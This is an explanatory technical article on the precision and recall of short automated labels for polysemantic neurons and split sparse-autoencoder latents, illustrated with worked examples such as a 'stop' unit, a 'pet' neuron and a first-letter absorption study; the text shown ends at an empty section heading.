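# Precision and recall of single-phrase labels for polysemantic units and split features

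## What makes a short label too broad or too narrow?

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe what the internal parts of another neural network respond to. A neural network passes its input through layers of neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its activation, for every piece of input. In a language model, the pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If a neuron has a high activation on "Tuesday" and "Friday" and zero activation on almost all other tokens, a natural label is "days of the week".

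Networks have too many neurons for people to label by hand. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) therefore used GPT-4 to write labels for the neurons of the older, smaller GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of labels at about 300,000.

A label can describe a neuron or another unit of a network. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network whose activity on an input can be expressed as a single number. A unit is polysemantic when it responds to several concepts that a person would call unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean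 text.

Neurons of that kind led researchers to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train on the activations of one layer of the model under study. Its encoder turns the layer's activation vector $x$ into a list of numbers, usually a much longer one, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

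Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that direction in the current input. Each $f_i$ is a latent, which many papers call a feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. One latent's strongest activations were almost all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

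Researchers choose how many latents a dictionary of directions has, and this affects what each latent responds to. In feature splitting, several more selective latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller dictionary. A label that fit the original latent may then be too broad for each of the new ones.

### From activations to a phrase

Researchers usually label a unit in three steps. They collect inputs that activate it, have a language model (the explainer) write a phrase that covers those inputs, and have a language model (the scorer) test the phrase. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source version of this method, whose settings indicate roughly how much evidence supports a label.

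They first ran the model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent was active. This gave few or no examples for many latents. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9b, an average of 15% of the latents in a layer never activated, and 30% activated no more than 200 times.

For each latent, the explainer, Llama 3.1 70b Instruct, received 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. One latent was active in passages such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The resulting label described prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal. Read literally, this label also fits "climb" and "into", but the activating passages don't show whether the latent is inactive on those words.

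In the last step the scorer receives the label and further passages, and predicts from the label alone where the unit is active. Three versions of this test are common:

- In simulation, the scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.
- In detection, the scorer decides for each whole passage whether it activates the unit.
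- In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on the right ones.

All three remain in use: *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) includes prompts for each.

### Precision and recall of a label

Detection treats the label as a yes-or-no classifier. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, described this view in a July 2024 blog post. A label is used to predict whether a unit is active in a given text, and the prediction can be wrong either because the unit is inactive when predicted active or because it is active when predicted inactive. This view ignores how strongly the unit fires. Paulo and colleagues justify the simplification by pointing out that latents are rarely active. Most of the variation in a latent's activity is between "off" and "on", so a predictor that gets the on-off pattern right and guesses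 the average strength captures most of that variation.

Let $A$ be the set of test inputs that activate the unit, and $L$ the set of test inputs that fit the label. Then

$$\text{label precision} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|L|} \qquad \text{label recall} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A|}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,|A \cap L|}{|A| + |L|}$$

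Label precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that also activate the unit, and a label with low precision is too broad. Label recall is the share of inputs activating the unit that also fit the label, and a label with low recall is too narrow. F1 combines the two and lies closer to the lower one.

By design, these formulas exclude inputs that neither fit the label nor activate the unit. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, includes them, so a label that fits no input would be 99.99% accurate for a latent that fires on one passage in ten thousand.

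Huang and colleagues use these definitions, and their audit of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons shows that one label can be both too broad and too narrow. The label "days of the week" was too broad because its neuron fired for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday". It was also too narrow because the neuron fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Across 300 labels sampled from those with the best simulation scores, average precision was 0.64, average recall 0.50 and average F1 0.56.

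Someone also has to decide which inputs fit a label, because ordinary phrases can be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues discuss the label "years between 2000 and 2003", which may or may not include 2000 and 2003. They chose the inclusive reading. The exclusive reading would change $L$, and with it precision and recall, even though the neuron and the phrase stay the same.

### "Stop" after "don't" or "won't"

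While working on the project reported in Bills and colleagues, Leo Gao found a neuron that *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes as active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". EleutherAI retells this now common example as a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and uses it to separate the two errors. The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it includes uses of "stop" that don't follow either word, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't stop".

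Neither source gives counts, so these numbers are invented. Suppose "stop" appears 1,000 times in a body of text, 60 times after "don't" and 40 times after "won't", and the unit fires on exactly those 100.

| Label | Inputs that fit | Of these, active | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
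| any verb after "don't" | 3,000 | 60 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The label "any verb after 'don't'" is both too broad and too narrow, since it includes "don't go" and excludes "won't stop". The label "the word 'stop'" is more misleading in practice. Every passage in which the unit fires contains that word, so checking only those passages won't show that the label is too broad. Gao and colleagues report that a label of this kind scored highly under the simulation method of Bills and colleagues, and that the problem gets worse as SAEs get larger and their latents more specific.

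### The "pet" neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues work through a smaller example. Their test set has six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A hypothetical neuron fires only on the three pets. They score four candidate labels by precision, recall and intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of inputs in both $A$ and $L$ divided by the number in at least one of them. The F1 column below uses the formula above.

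| Label | Pictures that fit | Precision | Recall | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

"Pet" ties with "animal" on recall and with "dog" and "cat" on precision, so neither metric alone can single it out as the best label. IoU and F1 both rank "pet" first, and they always rank labels in the same order because F1 equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$. Oikarinen and colleagues base general sanity tests for scoring methods on this example.

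"Dog" scores higher than "animal" for this neuron on these six pictures, but that ranking depends on which pictures are tested. Adding six more pictures of wild animals lowers the precision of "animal" to 0.25 and its F1 to 0.40, while the scores for "dog" stay the same. Removing the bear, the monkey and the flamingo makes "animal" a perfect label. Those three pictures are hard negatives, inputs that fit the label or resemble the ones that activate the unit but don't activate it. A test set without hard negatives can't show that a label is too broad. Pictures of cars would not help, because they fit none of the four labels.

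### When a unit counts as active

Activations are continuous, so defining the set $A$ requires a threshold. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero. Oikarinen and colleagues count only the highest activations, for example the top 5%, and usually choose the percentage that works best on a small validation sample of neurons.

Raising the threshold shrinks $A$ but doesn't change $L$, so label precision can only fall or stay the same. Label recall usually rises, because strong activations tend to match the label better than weak ones.

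Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data and 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Its share was 25% among the weakest activations and 98% among activations above 5. The label "Arabic script" therefore has a recall of 0.81 at a threshold of zero and 0.98 at a threshold of five. Its precision is below 1 at both thresholds because the latent does not fire on some Arabic tokens, including several cases of the prefix "al-", where another Arabic latent fires instead.

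Similarly, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits its latent's strongest activations but is too narrow for the full range. Templeton and colleagues report that the latent activates more weakly on other bridges, monuments and nearby tourist attractions.

Bricken and colleagues defend focusing on the strongest activations because these have larger effects on the model's predictions. This is reasonable for studying what a latent does, but it helps less if someone treats any activity as a sign that the concept is present, since they will also encounter weak activations. Precision and recall depend on the activation threshold, so the figures mean little without it.

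The size of an "input" also matters, because detection counts whole passages and fuzzing counts marked tokens. Paulo and colleagues note that a label can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection if it names the right tokens but omits the required context, especially when the tokens are common words.

### The same words with opposite meanings

The definitions above treat the unit's activity as the truth and the label as the prediction. It is equally valid to treat the concept as the truth and measure how well the unit detects it, which swaps false positives with false negatives and precision with recall. Oikarinen and colleagues call the choice arbitrary and warn that it causes published definitions to conflict.

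Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, treat the unit as the detector. They studied neurons in an image network trained to recognise scenes, and said that a neuron has high recall when most images of its target concept activate it. In the terms used above, that is label precision. Anthropic's papers have the same orientation with another pair of words. For Bricken and colleagues a latent is sensitive if it is usually on when the context is present, and specific if the context is usually present when the latent is on. Templeton and colleagues keep that meaning of specificity. (In medical statistics "specificity" means something else again, the share of negative cases that a test correctly leaves unflagged.)

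Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use the term "sensitivity" for a measure that doesn't involve a label. They had a language model write new texts similar to a latent's activating examples and measured how often the latent fired on them.

| Source | Term | What it measures | Equivalent for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Oikarinen and colleagues | precision | of inputs that fit the label, share that activate the unit | label precision |
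| Huang and colleagues, Oikarinen and colleagues | recall | of inputs that activate the unit, share that fit the label | label recall |
| Dalal and colleagues | recall | of inputs that fit the label, share that activate the unit | label precision |
| Dalal and colleagues | precision | of inputs that activate the unit, share that fit the label | label recall |
| Bricken and colleagues | sensitivity | when the context is present, the latent is on | label precision |
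| Bricken and colleagues, Templeton and colleagues | specificity | when the latent is on, the context is present | label recall |
| Tian and colleagues | sensitivity | share of new texts, similar to the activating ones, that activate the latent | label precision, if the label were perfect |

The terms "too broad" and "too narrow" can easily mislead, as they do for one neuron from Dalal and colleagues labeled "central reservation", the strip that divides the two sides of a main road. The neuron activates on 95.5% of images of central reservations, but also on 85.0% of images without one, so the label is far too narrow. The share of other images that activate it falls to 19.7% at a threshold of 40% of the neuron's maximum activation, and to 2.9% at 60%.

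These percentages for other images are false positive rates, which differ from both precision and recall, and Dalal and colleagues misinterpret one of them. They found that 12.4% of images without a buffet activate the "buffet" neuron above 20% of its maximum, and they infer that a detection at that level is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But the share of wrong detections also depends on how rare buffets are. If one image in a hundred shows a buffet, then 9,900 of 10,000 images show none, and about 1,225 of those activate the neuron above that level. At most 84 of the 100 buffet images do, since only 83.6% activate it at any strength. More than nine in ten detections would then be wrong.

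Tian and colleagues had a good reason to leave labels out, because low label precision has two possible causes. The phrase may be badly chosen, or the latent may miss some cases of the concept that its other activations point to. Absorption, in which a general latent doesn't fire because a more specific one does, is a known cause of such misses. Of 1,347 latents with high automated interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts written to resemble their examples. A narrower phrase might describe such a latent correctly, if anyone could find the pattern in what it misses. The cause makes no difference to someone reading the label, because either way the phrase fits inputs on which the latent doesn't fire.

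### Why a short phrase forces a choice

The formulas allow a label to score 1 on both precision and recall. "Pet" does so because English has a word for exactly the inputs on which that neuron fires. The two measures conflict when no such word exists.

Adding a condition to a label, such as "after 'don't'", makes fewer inputs fit, so recall falls or stays the same. Precision rises if the condition is well chosen, but a badly chosen one can reduce both precision and recall to zero. For example, "'stop' after 'please'" fits none of the inputs that activate the example unit. Adding an alternative, such as "or 'won't'", makes more inputs fit, so recall rises or stays the same, and precision falls unless the added inputs also activate the unit.

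An exact label for the "stop" unit needs one condition and one alternative, and an explainer that has to be briefer must drop one of them. Dropping the condition gives "the word 'stop'", which is too broad, while dropping the alternative gives "'stop' after 'don't'", which is too narrow. These are the two faulty labels that EleutherAI gives. An exact label for the neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text would be longer still, because it needs three alternatives in addition to any conditions.

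Paulo and colleagues found the same conflict when they varied the passages given to the explainer. Passages from the top of the activation range often produced concise, specific labels that didn't cover the weaker activations. Passages from across the whole range produced labels with wider coverage, but some were too broad to be informative.

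## What can one phrase say about a unit that responds to unrelated concepts?

An exact label for a polysemantic unit has to cover several unrelated groups of inputs, or modes. The simplest model of such a unit is a logical OR: the unit is active if the input belongs to the first mode, or the second, or any other, and inactive otherwise. With modes $M_1, \dots, M_k$, the set of activating inputs is

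$$A = M_1 \cup M_2 \cup \dots \cup M_k$$

and mode $i$ has the share $s_i = |M_i| / |A|$. The shares add up to 1 if no input belongs to two modes, which the examples below assume. Like precision and recall, the model depends on the activation threshold. If one mode produces only weak activations, a higher threshold removes it from $A$, and the unit then looks simpler than it is.

### What an explainer can write

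Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 of the one million passages in a text collection: 500 recipes, 300 court rulings and 200 weather reports. The collection contains no other passages of these kinds. An explainer could name one kind of passage, list several, look for a broader term that covers all three, or use a vague phrase.

| Label | Inputs that fit | Of these, active | Precision | Recall | F1 |
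|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recipes | 500 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| weather reports | 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| recipes and court rulings | 800 | 800 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| recipes, court rulings and weather reports | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| documents with a standard layout | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| various terms | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

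A label that names one mode is too narrow, and how narrow depends on which mode the explainer picks. The explainer tends to pick the mode that is most common in the passages it receives, which may not be the unit's largest. A broader label, "documents with a standard layout", covers all three modes but also fits invoices, timetables and CVs, which don't activate the unit. An even broader label, such as "various terms", has perfect recall only because it fits everything.

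Listing modes gives the best scores, and the list doesn't have to be exact to be worth extending. Suppose a new item brings in $n$ further inputs, of which $t$ activate the unit. From the formula for F1, the score rises whenever

$$\frac{t}{n} > \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A| + |L|} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

where $L$ and $F_1$ belong to the label before the addition. Starting from "recipes", with an F1 of 0.67, a second item helps if more than a third of the inputs it adds activate the unit. If the explainer adds "court documents", and that phrase fits the 300 rulings plus 300 contracts on which the unit is silent, F1 still rises to 0.76.

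A list of three modes is already long for a short label, and some units need more. Methods such as PRISM and *NeuronScope* (2026) drop the single-phrase requirement and write several phrases for each unit.

Mixed labels can occur even when a method gives each unit several phrases. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that sorts a unit's strongly activating excerpts into five clusters and has a language model write a phrase for each. One resulting phrase for a GPT-2 XL neuron, "Infants, food, and crafting", lists three separate topics. Another, "Actions or states of being, often ongoing or recently completed", fits almost any text.

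A third label includes the health benefits of avocado, colour testing tools, teriyaki chicken wings and the identification of blood parasites in reptiles. These items are more likely the topics of individual excerpts than the unit's modes. If a label lists eight such items, and each fits five different inputs among the unit's 1,000 activating inputs and nothing else, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.04.

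The explainer's instructions also affect the label. The PRISM prompt forbids listing the highlighted words and asks for "overarching concepts instead". This stops the explainer from copying out tokens, which is sensible when the passages share one theme, but it also encourages an umbrella term for a mixed group even when no good one exists.

### When an umbrella term beats the largest mode

Suppose an umbrella term covers every mode, so that its recall is 1, and has precision $p$. Suppose a rival label names one mode exactly, so that its precision is 1 and its recall is that mode's share $s$. Their F1 scores are

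$$F_1^{\text{umbrella}} = \frac{2p}{1+p} \qquad F_1^{\text{one mode}} = \frac{2s}{1+s}$$

Both F1 scores have the form $2x/(1+x)$, which rises as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, so the umbrella term has the higher F1 only when $p > s$.

Because $p = |A|/|L|$, the umbrella term must fit fewer than $|A|/s$ inputs. For the invented unit, it must fit fewer than 2,000 to beat "recipes" and fewer than 1,250 to beat "recipes and court rulings", whose combined share is 0.8. "Documents with a standard layout" fits 10,000, so it does worse than both.

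Umbrella terms compare better with labels that name a single mode when a unit has many small modes. If a unit has ten equal modes, a label that names one of them has a recall of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18. The umbrella label "documents with a standard layout" has the same F1, and neither label would be much use.

The rule assumes that the one-mode label is exact. If "recipes" fitted 1,000 passages and the unit fired on only half of them, the label's precision and recall would both be 0.5, and an umbrella term would beat it with any precision above one third. The value of $p$ also depends on the test set. In a test with 1,000 active and 1,000 inactive passages, "various terms" has a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, which ties with an exact "recipes" label even though "various terms" contains no information about the unit.

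### Why unrelated modes rarely share a name

The hypothetical "pet" neuron described by Oikarinen and colleagues is also an OR. It responds to dogs and to cats, and "pet" covers both exactly. English has a word for this set because people keep dogs and cats for similar reasons and often need to talk about them together.

Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Nobody has had a similar reason to name this group of inputs, and a term that covers both English dialogue and Korean text will probably cover most other writing too. Suppose the neuron fires on 1% of passages, split equally among the four kinds of input. An umbrella term would then have to fit fewer than 4% of all passages to have a higher F1 than the name of one kind. "Text" fits every passage and has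 an F1 of 0.02, compared with 0.40 for "Korean text".

Image networks have similar units. Bricken and colleagues mention a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The phrase "things with a front" covers both, but it also covers houses, shirts and people. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions vision neurons that fire on clusters such as "poetry" and "dice".

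### Why networks have mixed units

Bricken and colleagues give superposition as one potential cause of polysemantic neurons. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature its own combination of neurons. There are more combinations than neurons, so each neuron belongs to several combinations and fires for several features. The features remain distinguishable if each is rare, because few are present at once and the other neurons in the combination help to identify which. Korean text and HTTP requests seldom appear in the same passage, so they can share a neuron with little confusion. Their seldom appearing together is probably also part of why they look unrelated to a person.

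*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) summarises research on toy models in which the most common and important features get their own neurons while rarer ones share neurons. Its own experiments found clear examples of both arrangements in real language models. Superposition is still a hypothesis about networks in general, and a survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), lists it as one.

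Mixed units can also arise without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a single neuron that is either on or off. The data contain four features, A, B, C and D, which are equally common and never occur together, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts the token correctly in a quarter of cases and has to guess among three tokens in the rest. If it fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two. The average losses, which measure prediction error, are

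$$\text{A only: } \tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82 \qquad \text{A or B: } \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

The mixed neuron gives the lower loss, so training favours it. The calculation would give the same result for any pair of features, related or not, so it is no reason to expect one name to fit both modes.

It is harder to establish how many units are mixed. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 GPT-2 neurons, or 1.7%. The others aren't necessarily polysemantic, because the explainer may have missed a simple pattern or the scorer may have applied a good label badly. Bills and colleagues add that a neuron might represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for.

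Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reduce the problem but don't remove it. They are trained to minimise squared reconstruction error, and Bricken and colleagues note that with this kind of loss a mixed solution may do no better than a pure one. Mixing would then lose the advantage it had in the one-neuron example, but it could still occur, because the two solutions would be tied. Among the four models that Kopf and colleagues tested, SAE latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, had the most closely related sets of phrases. In an SAE on GPT-2 Small, however, one cluster of a latent's excerpts received a phrase covering commercial enterprises, places of residence, family members and sports.

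### A neuron with two verdicts

It can be hard to tell whether a unit is mixed, as with unit 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL. Kopf and colleagues trace an earlier verdict on this unit to a list that OpenAI published with its neuron labels. The list's heading, which the index site Ecosyste.ms reproduces, is "Neurons that score high on random, possibly monosemantic?", with the question mark in OpenAI's original.

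The heading suggests that the labels on the list did well on randomly chosen text. That would be some evidence that the labels don't miss modes, since a random sample contains each mode in roughly its true proportion. It would not be conclusive, because simulation scores measure correlation, and a few very strong activations from one mode can outweigh many weak ones from another.

PRISM produced several phrases for the same unit. One describes numerical quantities and time periods, another personal experiences or opinions, and a third the indefinite articles "a" and "an". To test each phrase, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fit it and compared the unit's average activation on these with its activation on 1,000 random texts. Their score, AUC, is the probability that a text written for the phrase activates the unit more than a random one does. All three phrases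 scored between 0.98 and 0.99, where 0.5 would be chance.

If the phrases describe three separate modes, a label that names only one is too narrow, and no ordinary term covers all three. The earlier verdict would then be an example of what Kopf and colleagues call "an illusion of monosemanticity" in their slides for the paper.

The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the unit responds only to indefinite articles. Texts about quantities and time contain phrases such as "a dozen" and "a week", and personal stories contain "a friend" and "a great time". PRISM groups whole 512-token excerpts by their meaning, so a unit that fires on indefinite articles could easily yield one cluster about quantities and another about personal experiences. High AUC scores for all three phrases would not rule this out, because texts written for any of them would contain indefinite articles. The number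 of phrases doesn't rule it out either, because PRISM writes five for every unit.

One way to decide would be to write texts about quantities and personal experiences without using "a" or "an". If the unit didn't activate on them, it would have one mode and OpenAI's guess would have been right. If it activated as strongly as before, the case for several modes would be much stronger. Until someone runs this test, unit 3815 is good evidence that at least one careful reading of a unit can be wrong, but weaker evidence about which reading is wrong.

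### "Unrelated" is a human judgement

A polysemantic unit is defined as one that responds to concepts a person would call unrelated, and people divide up the world partly according to the words they have. The forum post *polysemanticity is a misnomer* raises this objection and suggests that a multilingual language model may contain a statistical partition of concepts that is less tied to any one language. If researchers took that partition as the standard, each neuron would represent one concept by definition. This would change only the terminology, because a person reading a label would still need it in words they know.

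Kopf and colleagues measure how related a unit's five phrases are by converting them into vectors with a text-embedding model and averaging the similarity between each pair. They count a unit with a low average as polysemantic. They compared these scores with ratings from seven people, who wrote their own labels for the clusters of eight units and rated how similar those labels were. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, the human rating was 0.40 and the automatic score was 0.38, on a scale where 1 means closely related. An SAE latent whose phrases all concerned time scored high on both measures.

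This agreement shows that the automatic score is a fair substitute for human opinion about a set of phrases. It is weaker evidence about the unit, because both people and the embedding model compare the phrases' meanings. If the unit responds to something else, such as spelling, they can agree and both be wrong.

The GPT-2 Small SAE results include the phrase "International Business Machines (a technology company) and cystic fibrosis", which probably lists two examples of a single mode. Although the company and the disease seem unrelated, "IBM" and "fibrosis" both contain the letters "ib", and another phrase in the same results describes a substring "ib" or "ibr", often within a person's name. If the latent fires on those letters, the label about IBM and cystic fibrosis is too narrow, since it leaves out names such as "Ibrahim".

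The opposite mistake is also possible, because a determined search will find something in common between almost any two inputs. Precision can test whether a shared property explains the latent's activity. If most inputs that contain "ib" activate the latent, the shared letters explain its activity and there is one mode. If only one in ten does, "ib" is another umbrella term, with a precision of 0.1, and the explainer would do better to name any mode with a share above 0.1. This test still requires someone to think of the property and put it into words. Bills and colleagues consider it possible that a neuron represents a single concept that has no name. That concept would be an exact umbrella, but the explainer would have no phrase for it.

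## How does feature splitting change the right level of detail?

Even a latent with a single mode has no fixed right label, because feature splitting can divide its inputs among several latents in a larger or sparser dictionary. Each of those latents then needs its own label.

### Why one latent becomes several

Training an SAE involves a tradeoff between low reconstruction error and few active latents. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a sparser dictionary has a lower L0.

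Suppose a model represents algebra text as $m + a$ and geometry text as $m + g$, where $m$ stands for mathematics, $a$ for algebra and $g$ for geometry. The three directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the two kinds of text are equally common. Three possible dictionaries compare as follows:

| Directions in the dictionary | Latents active per input | Squared error |
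|---|---|---|
| $m + \tfrac{1}{2}(a + g)$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $m$, $a$ and $g$ | 2 | 0 |
| $m + a$ and $m + g$ | 1 | 0 |

If the dictionary has room for only one latent, the best direction is the average of the activations for the two kinds of text. This latent fires on all the mathematical text, but its reconstruction misses a quarter of each activation's squared length. Adding specific latents for algebra and geometry removes the error. If the dictionary also keeps a general latent for $m$, two latents fire on every input. Folding $m$ into both specific latents gives an equally good reconstruction with only one latent active, so the pressure for sparsity favours this arrangement, which leaves no latent for mathematics as a whole.

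Latents split in a larger dictionary because it has room for more specific directions, and in a sparser one because a general latent firing alongside a specific one adds extra activity. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes the same outcome for punctuation, where a general latent is replaced by separate ones for commas, periods and question marks, and the direction of each implicitly contains "punctuation mark".

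Bricken and colleagues observed splitting in dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents trained on the same layer. The smallest had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The middle one had three, and the largest had many more. In the middle dictionary, one of the three responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third responded mostly to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. It had no apparent rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces.

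The smallest dictionary also had a latent that fired most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose. The largest had separate latents for "the" in machine learning, in abstract algebra and topology, and in writing about gravitation and field theory. Latents at one size can both split and merge to form those at the next, so these refinements do not form a simple tree.

### What splitting does to a label

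Suppose a latent fires on all 1,000 mathematical inputs in a collection and on nothing else, so "mathematics" is an exact label. In a larger dictionary, three latents replace it, firing respectively on the 500 algebra inputs, 300 geometry inputs and 200 statistics inputs.

| Inputs that activate the latent | Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 1,000 | mathematics | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
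| all 1,000 | algebra | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 500 algebra | mathematics | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 500 algebra | algebra | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 statistics | mathematics | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

If someone copies the label "mathematics" to the algebra latent, recall stays at 1 but precision falls to 0.5. The right phrase is now "algebra", which would have been too narrow for the original latent. When a latent splits into $n$ equal parts, the old label has a precision of $1/n$ and an F1 of $2/(n+1)$ for each part, so with ten parts the F1 is 0.18.

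An explainer can make the same mistake without copying anything, because "mathematics" fits every passage that activates the algebra latent, just as "the word 'stop'" fits every passage that activates the "stop" unit. Testing the label on passages from the geometry latent would expose the error, so neighbouring latents are a useful source of test passages.

The narrower phrase can also be harder to find. Many people would recognise a string as base64, but few would notice that it decodes to readable text. As latents become more selective, a general phrase stays easy to write while its precision keeps falling.

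### Splits in a spelling task

In the mathematics example, the split latents divide all of the old latent's inputs among themselves. In absorption, the general latent remains but fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *A is for Absorption*.

They studied it with the task of identifying a word's first letter, where the correct answer is always known. They gave Google's Gemma-2-2B model prompts containing two solved examples and a new word, and recorded the model's activations at that word. They then trained a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier that tests whether the letter can be read from these activations. Finally, they looked for matching latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents per layer.

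To find splits, they used k-sparse probing, which trains a classifier on only the $k$ most useful latents. Adding a second latent helps little if one already captures "starts with N", but it improves the classifier sharply if two latents share "starts with L". They counted a split whenever an additional latent raised the classifier's F1 by more than 0.03.

In one SAE, this test identified the letter "L" as split. Latent 7112 fired on tokens starting with lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on those starting with uppercase "L". The label "starts with L" is too broad for either latent, but adding "lowercase" or "uppercase" fixes this. Chanin and colleagues regard such splits as mostly harmless, and whether one latent or two is more useful depends on the purpose. Splits were more frequent in sparser SAEs.

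No SAE latent classified first letters as well as the probes did, and the kind of error depended on sparsity. At low L0, the latents fired almost only on words with the right letter but missed many of those words. At high L0, they caught more of the words but also fired on others. Chanin and colleagues call the first pattern high precision and low recall, but the terms swap when the label is scored instead of the latent. The label "starts with S" tends to be too broad at low L0 and too narrow at high L0.

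### The "starts with S" latent that misses "short"

Latent 6510, in an SAE for layer 3 with an L0 of 59, looks like a detector for words that start with S and has an F1 of 0.81 at detecting them. It fires on most S words but does not fire on "short", although the model can spell "short" and the probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead.

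To test whether latent 1085 carries the missing information about the letter, Chanin and colleagues compared its direction with the probe's. The cosine similarity was only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but latent 1085 fired on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually fires. It therefore contributed about as much along the probe's direction as latent 6510 usually does. When they set latent 1085 to zero, the model's preference for the correct letter fell sharply. This effect disappeared when they first removed the probe's direction from the latent.

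They used a similar test to measure how common absorption is:

1. Find the latent, or the set of split latents, that represents a letter.
2. Collect words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all those latents are silent.
3. For each word, estimate how much each other latent contributes to the model's correct spelling.
4. Count an absorption if the top contributor's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

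$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

The rate rose with dictionary width and with sparsity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that average rates reached about 0.35. At that rate, "starts with S" can have a precision of at most about 0.65 on the words the probe gets right, even if applied to all the split latents together.

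Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs for two other small language models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The exact rates are less certain than the pattern. Shi and colleagues note that the rates depend on three hand-set thresholds and come without an estimate of false positives. The measure also misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed information or the general latent fires weakly. It stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already moved the letter information to another token.

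*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight standard tests for SAEs, adapted the measure to cover weak firing, shared absorption and later layers. In a simple reading from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the absorption score is 30% if the main "starts with S" latent misses three of ten S words and other latents cover them. The label's precision is then 0.7.

### Why training favours the gaps

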